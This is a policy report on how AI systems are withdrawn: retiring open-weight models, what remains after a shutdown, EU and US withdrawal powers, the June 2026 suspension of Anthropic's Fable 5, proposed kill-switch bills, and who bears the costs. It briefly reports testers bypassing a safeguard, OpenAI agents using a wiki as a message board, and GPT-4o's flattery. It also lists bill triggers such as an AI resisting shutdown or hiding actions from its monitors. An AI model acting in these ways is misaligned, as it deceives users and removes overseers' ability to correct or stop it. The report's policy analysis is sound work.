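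Use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have declined after Runway removed it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a newer version, SDXL, together had 5 million monthly downloads in 2025, fewer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had before the removal. But the two counts may not be comparable, and some of the downloads were probably automatic.

Runway's decision was a weak test of what withdrawal can do, because the company deleted only its own page and Hugging Face let others replace it. A hosting site that refused every copy would probably have reduced downloads much further, but it could not have removed the millions of copies already on people's computers.

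### Who can still limit the use of old copies

Anyone trying to retire an open-weight model has to act through the businesses that help people find it, run it or make money from it.

| Who can act | What they can do | Use that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Delete the model and refuse new uploads | People who have a copy or find another site |
| Cloud companies | Stop offering the model and forbid customers to run it | People with suitable computers of their own, and customers who break the rules unnoticed |
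| App stores, search engines and payment firms | Remove, hide or stop payments to products built on the model | People who run the model themselves |
| Businesses that use the model | Replace it in their products | Private individuals and criminals |
| The developer | Sue people who break the model's licence | Anyone the developer can't identify or afford to sue |

Hosting sites could affect most downloads by acting on a small number of models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing models from these sites as a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere.

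Some users will work hard to keep a model available. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai deleted models for making images of particular people, others uploaded them to Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose. A site that waits for complaints would probably miss these models, so it would have to inspect the files. Hosting sites would also need to cooperate, because when one site bans a model, users take it to another.

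Cloud companies have more influence over new models than old ones. The largest recent open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so their users usually have to rent it. Older models tend to be much smaller. The average downloaded model had about 827 million weights in 2023, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, compared with nearly 21 billion in 2025.

App stores, search engines and payment firms matter most when users can't run a model themselves. In 2023 researchers found dozens of services, many using open-weight image generators, that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Customers found these services through Google and paid by credit card. Experts writing in IEEE Spectrum wanted app stores to remove such products, search engines to hide them and payment firms to stop serving them. Someone with no technical skill would then find it much harder to make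 fake nudes, even if the models remained available.

Licences have done little so far. Companies including Meta and Stability AI have released open-weight models under terms that forbid various harmful uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported no known case of a developer going to court to enforce such terms, even where the misuse was clear.

Businesses are probably the easiest users to move off an old model, because regulators know where to find them, customers can set conditions in contracts, and injured people can sue them. Retiring an open-weight model therefore ends most of its commercial use and makes casual misuse harder, but it will not stop a determined criminal who already has the file.

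### What remains after a shutdown

Switching off even a hosted model may leave effects behind. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, divides them into six kinds:

- people's lost trust in the organisation that used the system
- responsibility for repairs that nobody accepts
- skills that staff have lost
- records that still contain the system's classifications
- procedures designed around its answers
- harm to people that nobody has put right

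The paper is conceptual. It proposes these categories and illustrates them with two cases, but does not measure how common any of them are.

The better-documented case is from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, some went bankrupt, and in more than 1,600 cases youth-protection services took children from their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm was only part of the cause, since officials made the accusations and demanded the money, but switching it off did not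 cancel any of the families' debts.

Frimpong's other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from past hiring, which had favoured men, and marked down applications containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project because it could not reliably correct the bias. Recruiters had seen the tool's recommendations for years and might have picked up its bias, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference. Nobody has published evidence of how Amazon's recruiters behaved afterwards.

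Records can carry a system's mistakes into its replacement. If a benefits office keeps the old system's risk scores and uses them to train a new one, the new system may learn to flag the same people. To prevent this, the office would have to find and remove those scores before training, which is only possible if it recorded where they came from.

Models derived from an old one can also stay in use after it shuts down. Developers often train a new model on answers from an older, larger one, and the new model keeps what it learned. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* found that 52 original models accounted for 80% of the modified versions it counted. An unsafe model among those 52 could have thousands of modified versions. Some may no longer have the flaw and others may be worse, so a regulator would need to test the popular ones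 separately.

Procedures that depend on a model can also outlast it. For instance, a laboratory may have written its methods around one version. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that 34.3% of scientific papers using the main companies' closed models relied on at least one that had already been shut down. Other researchers can no longer exactly repeat the parts of those studies that used the discontinued models.

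Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations that withdraw an AI system. They would preserve its past decisions, search their records for its classifications, check whether staff can still do the work without it, and keep an appeals process open for people it harmed. They would also name an official responsible for whatever remains to be fixed. No organisation has tested the checklist. It asks organisations to collect evidence that those people could use against them in court, so the ones with the least to hide would be most likely to adopt it voluntarily. Frimpong therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly, as it does in aviation.

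## Can governments order the right withdrawals in time?

A withdrawal order does the most good if it stops a dangerous AI system early and leaves acceptable ones alone. Governments can already issue such orders, at least for systems that run on a company's own machines, and the US Congress is considering several new powers. The largest test so far, the June 2026 US order against Anthropic's newest models, was extremely fast but may have had the wrong target.

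### Orders under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also polices unsafe toys and machines, have the power to withdraw AI systems. The European Commission has that power over general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT.

A national authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. *Article 79*, the European Commission's online text of this procedure, gives the operator at most 15 working days to do so. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified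 if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans.

Those 15 days start only after the authority finishes its check, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the check. Most of the rules that the authority would check also don't apply yet. Until the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027, an authority worried about a hiring program may find few rules that the program could have broken.

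The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Cornelißen explains that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

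On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman raised the possibility of recalls while answering a question about OpenAI's agents, some of which had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission had already sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had filed an incident report, but the spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they confirmed it publicly. If the Commission also learned of it late, stronger powers would not have helped it act sooner.

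Banning a practice requires less judgment about models. To enforce the ban on AI systems that make fake nude images, in force since 2 December 2026, officials need to examine only a product's purpose and its safeguards against such images, not whether the model is dangerous in general. A company can comply by adding safeguards, without withdrawing the model. The ban still came late for many victims. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made such images of real women on a huge scale. Public pressure led xAI to restrict the feature within weeks, about ten months before the ban applied.

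Privacy law has worked faster. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

### Deleting models in the United States

The United States has no general law for withdrawing an unsafe AI model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has come closest by making companies delete models when it settles cases over unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' photos. The company had misled customers about how it used face recognition.

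The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a better example of an unsafe system. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted customers whom the system had wrongly matched. In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years and made it delete the images and the algorithms built from them. Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier.

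Unlike a shutdown, deletion stops the company from quietly bringing a model back. But the FTC has to show an unfair or deceptive practice. That is easier when a company has misused personal data or ignored false matches than when it has honestly described a powerful model that criminals might misuse. The government used export controls when it wanted to stop such a model in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

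Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating voluntary government oversight of advanced models. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of that oversight, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

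Testers at Amazon then bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the government to act. On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

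The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, and took effect immediately. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as the flaw. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. If that was true, the government had good reason to hurry. The safeguards were the difference between a public product and one that Anthropic itself would give only to vetted organisations, and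 attackers might have needed only a few days to find weaknesses they could exploit for months.

Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the testers' results were minor. It later tested other models and found that all of them, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A source close to the company denied that it had been slow or had refused to fix anything.

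The two sides cannot both be right about what the flaw exposed. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and the company says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is an interested party, and Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with officials on a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

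Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these commitments the government required. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that outsiders did not know what had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

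Export controls regulate who may have a product, so they were a poor way to deal with a weak safeguard. An American criminal could have used the flaw as easily as a foreign criminal could. Allied governments that relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access to it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer able to check nationality could obey such an order by cutting off only foreign users, but Americans could still use the dangerous feature.

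### What Congress might add

Several proposals would replace this improvisation with written rules for stopping a model. None was law in early December 2026. The most detailed on shutdowns is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a system, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after any of these incidents outside testing:

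- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from the people or programs monitoring it.
- It gets out of control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

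The order would have to be proportionate. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider a range of measures, from slowing the system or disabling one capability to suspending it or shutting it down. Users could also be moved to an earlier version, but only if the developer has kept one ready. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order where practicable, and let the department verify that it had complied.

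A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for breaking the bill's other rules. The smallest company covered would earn $500 million a year from its AI, or about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the same fine with about a seventh of its revenue. If that company thought the order was wrong, it might be tempted to ignore the order while challenging it in court.

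An agent that hides a trivial action from its monitor would meet the bill's third trigger, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill probably would not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026. Testers had bypassed a safeguard, and as far as anyone has reported, the model had neither caused serious damage nor pursued a goal of its own. The bill is designed for systems that misbehave, while the government was worried about people misusing a system that worked as intended.

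The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious attack or crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If such a risk is imminent, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter. The bill excludes help that is already publicly available, so the government would have had to answer Anthropic's argument that other tools could do the same.

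Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would require models to meet federal standards. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, describes its emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

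Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

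### Models too old or too small to count

The proposals mainly target the newest and largest models. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced that version, quotes a supporter who argues that tying the rules to heavy spending lets smaller developers focus on building.

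This focus makes sense for large cyberattacks, but it leaves out much of the harm that already happens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, a fifth of the FRONTIER threshold. GPT-4o, the model in several of the suicide lawsuits, was probably below the threshold too. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which criminals used to make child abuse images, cost well under $1 million to train. A larger model with GPT-4o's faults might still fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, because the bill counts harm from a single incident and the deaths that families blame on chatbots happened one at a time.

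The Kill Switch Act may also not cover developers that only publish open-weight models for download, because it applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar.

### How long everything takes

A typical hosted model lasts 16 months from release to shutdown, so rules that take longer will come too late for many of the models that prompted them.

| What has to happen | Time |
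|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts off Fable 5 after receiving the order | Same day |
| A developer obeys an order under Article 79 | Up to 15 working days |
| A leading model loses half of its market share | About 12 weeks |
| The government writes the first rules under the Kill Switch Act, once passed | 90 days |
| Large developers publish safety plans under the July FRONTIER Act, once passed | At least 1 year |
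| A developer shuts down a typical hosted model version | 16 months after release |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect, once passed | 18 months |

Developers typically shut a model down 16 months after releasing it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 January 2027, a typical model released that day would be shut down in May 2028, two months before most of the act applied. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, from August 2026 to December 2027, also lasts 16 months.

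Congress also has to pass a bill first. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported in September that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of the AI bills before it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July version of the FRONTIER Act went to a House committee on 23 July, before Trahan revised it.

Slow lawmaking matters less if the law gives officials a power they can use quickly. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, though most of its other measures would take 18 months. Delay also matters less for rules about a practice or a shared safeguard, because a rule that comes too late for this year's image generators can still apply to next year's.

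Officials also need evidence, which can take longer to emerge than writing the order. The testers found Fable 5's flaw within three days of its release because they were looking for that kind of flaw. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months before the first family sued OpenAI over a death. An emergency power could have ended its use during those months only if somebody had gathered evidence of the danger sooner. Requiring companies to report incidents and let outsiders test models might therefore speed up withdrawals more than strengthening the power to order them. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

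Developers can sometimes act before any regulator could. Three days after releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI began reversing it. An authority using Article 79 would barely have begun its check by then.

### Two kinds of mistake

A government can leave a dangerous model in use, or it can remove an acceptable one. Making one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely. How sure officials should be before they act depends on how much each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, removing it is better than leaving it alone when:

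*p* × weekly harm if it is dangerous > (1 − *p*) × weekly cost of losing it if it is acceptable

Suppose a dangerous model would do $90 million of harm a week, and losing an acceptable one would cost its users and developer $10 million a week. Removing a model is then the better choice if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. If the two amounts were equal, officials should remove it only if that probability was above 50%.

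Officials usually have a third choice, which is to restrict part of the model. Suppose disabling its hacking abilities would prevent 80% of the harm and cost $2 million a week if the model was acceptable. The table gives the expected weekly loss in millions of dollars.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Leave it alone | Restrict part of it | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
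| 5% | 4.5 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 18.0 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Partial restriction has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 3% and 31%. Officials' estimates will often fall in this wide range during the first days after a worrying report. The figures are invented, and a real agency would have to guess at all of them, but the advantage of an intermediate step doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In the Fable 5 case, the filter that eventually solved the problem was a partial restriction. It took about two weeks to build and test, though a cruder filter that blocked far more requests might have been ready sooner.

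This calculation should count only the harm that removal would prevent, which is small if other models have the same weakness, as Anthropic argued in June. The government's best answer is that a small breach may lead to a larger one, so the tests should cover what attackers might do next as well as what the first testers did.

### Thresholds, notice and appeal

A high threshold for ordering withdrawals protects acceptable models. Under both Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act, officials would have to show that a large-scale disaster was imminent. They could rarely prove that in advance, so they would leave some dangerous models in use. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold of ten deaths or $100 million, but it counts only harm that has already happened. Past harm is much easier to prove, but a withdrawal ordered after it can't prevent the first disaster.

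Advance notice gives the developer a chance to correct the government's mistakes. An email to Anthropic with the testers' evidence and a deadline of a few days might have settled what the flaw exposed before anyone lost access. But if the government had been right about the danger, attackers would have had those extra days to exploit the flaw. The EU's structured dialogue leans towards caution about removal, while under the Kill Switch Act the order comes before any argument about it.

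Under that bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could end within a week if the department admitted its error. Otherwise, the company could ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The same court took nearly seven months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. If a review took that long for a model that lasts 16 months, winning would be a poor remedy.

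A short order that lapses unless officials renew it with evidence would limit the damage from mistakes. Renewal can become routine, though, as it did with the Department of Energy's orders for the Campbell coal plant. Making orders easy to undo also helps. A company can restart a suspended model if it has kept the weights, which is one reason for the Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve them. An FTC deletion order is permanent, so it should require stronger proof than a suspension.

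ARI, an American advocacy group, wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that somebody should test the shutdown procedure before an emergency. A company could rehearse by switching a small share of its users to an older model for an hour.

Better agreement about severity would reduce both kinds of mistake. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 flaw would score low on the first criterion. But the companies writing the scale are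 the ones that would receive withdrawal orders, so a lenient scale would suit all of them. Before relying on it, a regulator could have its own experts score past jailbreaks and compare their scores with the companies'.

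## Who bears the cost when a system is withdrawn?

Even a well-chosen withdrawal leaves some people worse off who did nothing wrong. They lose in different ways:

- Businesses have to rewrite and retest products they built on the system.
- Small buyers may find that switching costs more than the product is worth, and give it up.
- People attached to one model may get little comfort from a more capable one.
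- Researchers can no longer repeat the experiments they ran on it.
- People who rely on a free or cheap model may find that its replacement costs more.

Keeping an unsafe system in use also does harm, for example to the family of someone whom a chatbot encourages to hurt himself, or to a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. Those harmed are harder to count in advance because most of them don't yet know they will be affected, whereas a firm can estimate what next month's software changes will cost.

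### GPT-4o's two removals

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it in August 2025. Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so free users lost it permanently.

OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice before the final removal of GPT-4o in February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since made newer models warmer and added more ways to customise their replies.

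By OpenAI's count, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could mean several hundred thousand people, since OpenAI had reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The percentage also appears to include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among subscribers must have been higher.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025 to examine what protesters said they had lost when GPT-4o was withdrawn. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and 27% described attachment to it as a companion. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to having no choice, and posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to mention users' rights.

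In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Many posts gave two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model, and only about 1% for compensation or a similar remedy.

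These posts came from committed protesters (381 accounts for Lai and 6,270 for Wu), so they are better evidence of the kinds of loss than of how common each kind was. Wu also sorted the posts with a language model and has tested the reliability of only part of that sorting.

Some users tried to keep access to GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on their efforts three days before the shutdown, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI had kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but the newest fixed version it sells to developers through its API dates from November 2024. On 17 February, it withdrew the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates, so customers could still use an older GPT-4o but not the version many of them had been talking to.

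Other people thought the retirement was overdue. Families were already suing OpenAI over users' deaths. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote, in a post that Wu quotes, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety concern.

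The protesters' grief is a real harm, and fifteen days was very little time for someone who had relied on GPT-4o for over a year. But their grief doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have kept the model. The warmth that comforted some users may have deepened other users' dependence, and we can't tell from posts under a hashtag how many users were affected in each way.

### What a shutdown costs businesses

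*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence on businesses. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model, and matched 3,933 such changes to shutdowns by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After using a hand-checked sample to correct for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of genuine moves came after the shutdown date.

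Not all of those applications had broken. In the hand-checked sample, 40% of the late changes repaired something in live use, and 45% looked like planned work with no mention of a failure. Repairs were often slow, since only 27% of late changes arrived within a month of the shutdown. A few failures went unnoticed because the software hid them, as with a dog-breed identification program that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

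The work varied enormously with how the application used the model:

| Type of application | Typical lines of code added |
|---|---|
| Sends the model a prompt and uses the reply | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 63 |
| Has the model search a collection of documents | 155 |
| Uses a version of the model that the business trained further | 693 |

Counting lines of code leaves out most of the work of testing a new model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) used software for detecting abusive comments to show that a new model can make a working product worse. Yet fewer than 5% of the changes Kim studied mentioned a set of tests for comparing the old model with the new one. Many businesses apparently skipped this testing, which is worrying if the old model was withdrawn for safety reasons.

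Larger companies also have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. Analysts interviewed for *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) expect these later costs to exceed the cost of the switch but give no measured figures.

A small buyer may never earn back the cost of switching models. Suppose a shop's chatbot brings in $1,500 a year, and a contractor charges $3,000 to move it to a new model and test it. If the new model lasts the typical 16 months, the chatbot will earn only $2,000 before the shop has to pay for another move, so the owner shuts it down. Kim's data can't show how often this happens, because an abandoned project leaves no record of a move.

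Longer notice seems to help. After notices of 60 to 114 days from Anthropic, 89% of moves were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and only 13% were late. Kim's main estimate of the relationship can be written as:

odds of a late move = odds at 60 days × (days of notice ÷ 60)^(−1.36)

If 90% of moves are late after 60 days' notice, the odds of a late move are 9 to 1. Tripling the notice to 180 days multiplies those odds by about 0.22, to about 2 to 1, so 67% of moves would be late. A full year's notice would lower the share to about 44%. These estimates are rough. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan, and 97% of moves were late after six months' notice for another OpenAI model.

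### Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural phone networks

Physical equipment is far more expensive to replace. When the US government decided that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened national security, much of the burden fell on small rural phone companies. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on such equipment, according to a notice on OMB.report. In March 2020 a new law set up a programme to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing it.

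Fierce Network's *Union Wireless reckons with its Huawei LTE gear* reports that Union Wireless, a family company in Wyoming, for example, had spent more than $34 million on Huawei equipment and expected to pay about $110 million to replace it. That is roughly $3,700 for each of its approximately 30,000 mobile subscribers. One of its masts, near Grand Teton National Park, probably carries less than half an hour of calls a month, but some of those are emergency calls that no other network would carry.

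Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, which was $3.08 billion less than the approved costs of $4.98 billion, so the FCC could pay the small carriers only 39.5% of what they needed. In May 2024, the FCC told Congress that nearly 40% of the participants could not finish without more money, and that some might have to shut down networks that were the only ones in their area (FCC, 2024). By then it had granted 64 extensions, 52 of them at least partly because of the shortfall.

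In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and in 2025 the agency raised the small carriers' funding to 100% of their approved costs. Level 3, a larger carrier, got less than 30% of its costs. The work was still slow. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counted 53 completed projects out of 126 in June 2026, more than six years after the law passed. About 35% of the carriers reported trouble getting new equipment, and others lacked workers or permits, or had lost time to bad weather. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that 26 companies received more time that May.

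The public ended up paying, because in September 2026 the FCC repaid its loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, 2026). Underfunding the programme at the start therefore saved Congress little and left the suspect equipment in the networks for longer.

One argument against paying in full is that compensating everyone who ignored one warning makes the next easier to ignore. Small carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after a House committee's warning in 2012. But Union's chief executive says national security did not seem an issue when his company bought the equipment, more than ten years before 2024. A fairer programme might pay in full for equipment bought before an official warning and less for anything bought afterwards.

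### Coupons for old televisions

Before American television stations stopped analogue broadcasts in 2009, the government paid households. Millions of people had televisions that would stop working without a converter box, which typically cost $40 to $80. The government retired the old system to free frequencies for emergency services and new communications, not because it was unsafe.

Any household could ask for two coupons worth $40 each. NTIA, the agency in charge, explains in *Outside the Box* (2010) that it did not limit the coupons to poorer households because checking incomes would have taken too long. Some of the money therefore went to people who could easily have afforded a box.

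This coupon programme ran short of money too, reaching its spending limit on 4 January 2009, six weeks before the planned switch-off. Government auditors had warned of a late rush in 2008, noting that only 9% of households had asked for coupons although the switch could affect up to 35% (GAO, 2008). On 5 March 2009, more than 2.3 million households were still on the waiting list (NTIA, 2009). Congress delayed the switch by four months and added $650 million to the original $1.5 billion.

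People eventually used almost 35 million coupons. The share of households unable to receive digital television fell from 6.8% in December 2008 to 0.5% in October 2009. NTIA credits the coupons for this drop, though some households would have bought a box or a new television anyway. In July 2009, 54% of the homes still without a signal had incomes below $25,000, according to TV Technology's *Government DTV coupon program ends, American households nearly all covered*.

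Coupons worked because every household needed much the same cheap box, whereas each phone company had to redesign its own network and document the expense. The FCC programme had received 57,743 claims for payment by the end of May 2026. Some AI customers are like the households and others are like the phone companies. A fixed payment would suit a business that needs to change six lines of code and run some tests, but a company that has trained its own version of a model would need an individual assessment.

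### How the four routes spread the cost

| Route | Who pays at first | Help for people who lose the system |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The developer and its customers | Whatever lawmakers fund, which may be nothing |
| Liability | The developer and its insurer, then customers through higher prices | Usually none, since damages go to people the system injured |
| Procurement | The public agency and its supplier | The agency's own budget for a replacement |
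| Market displacement | The last users, and anyone the system harms before they leave | Whatever notice the developer chooses to give |

The losses from market displacement look small partly because nobody adds them up. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, no official had to estimate what users would lose or decide whether to compensate them. People harmed while an unsafe model slowly loses customers also get no help unless they can sue.

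A mandate makes it easier to identify who loses. The rural carriers could document what they had bought under the old rules and spent under the new ones, and they knew to ask the government that changed the rules to pay. This doesn't guarantee a good result, as the years of reimbursement at 39.5% showed. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026, by contrast, could blame either the government or Anthropic, and neither had a duty to pay for their lost work.

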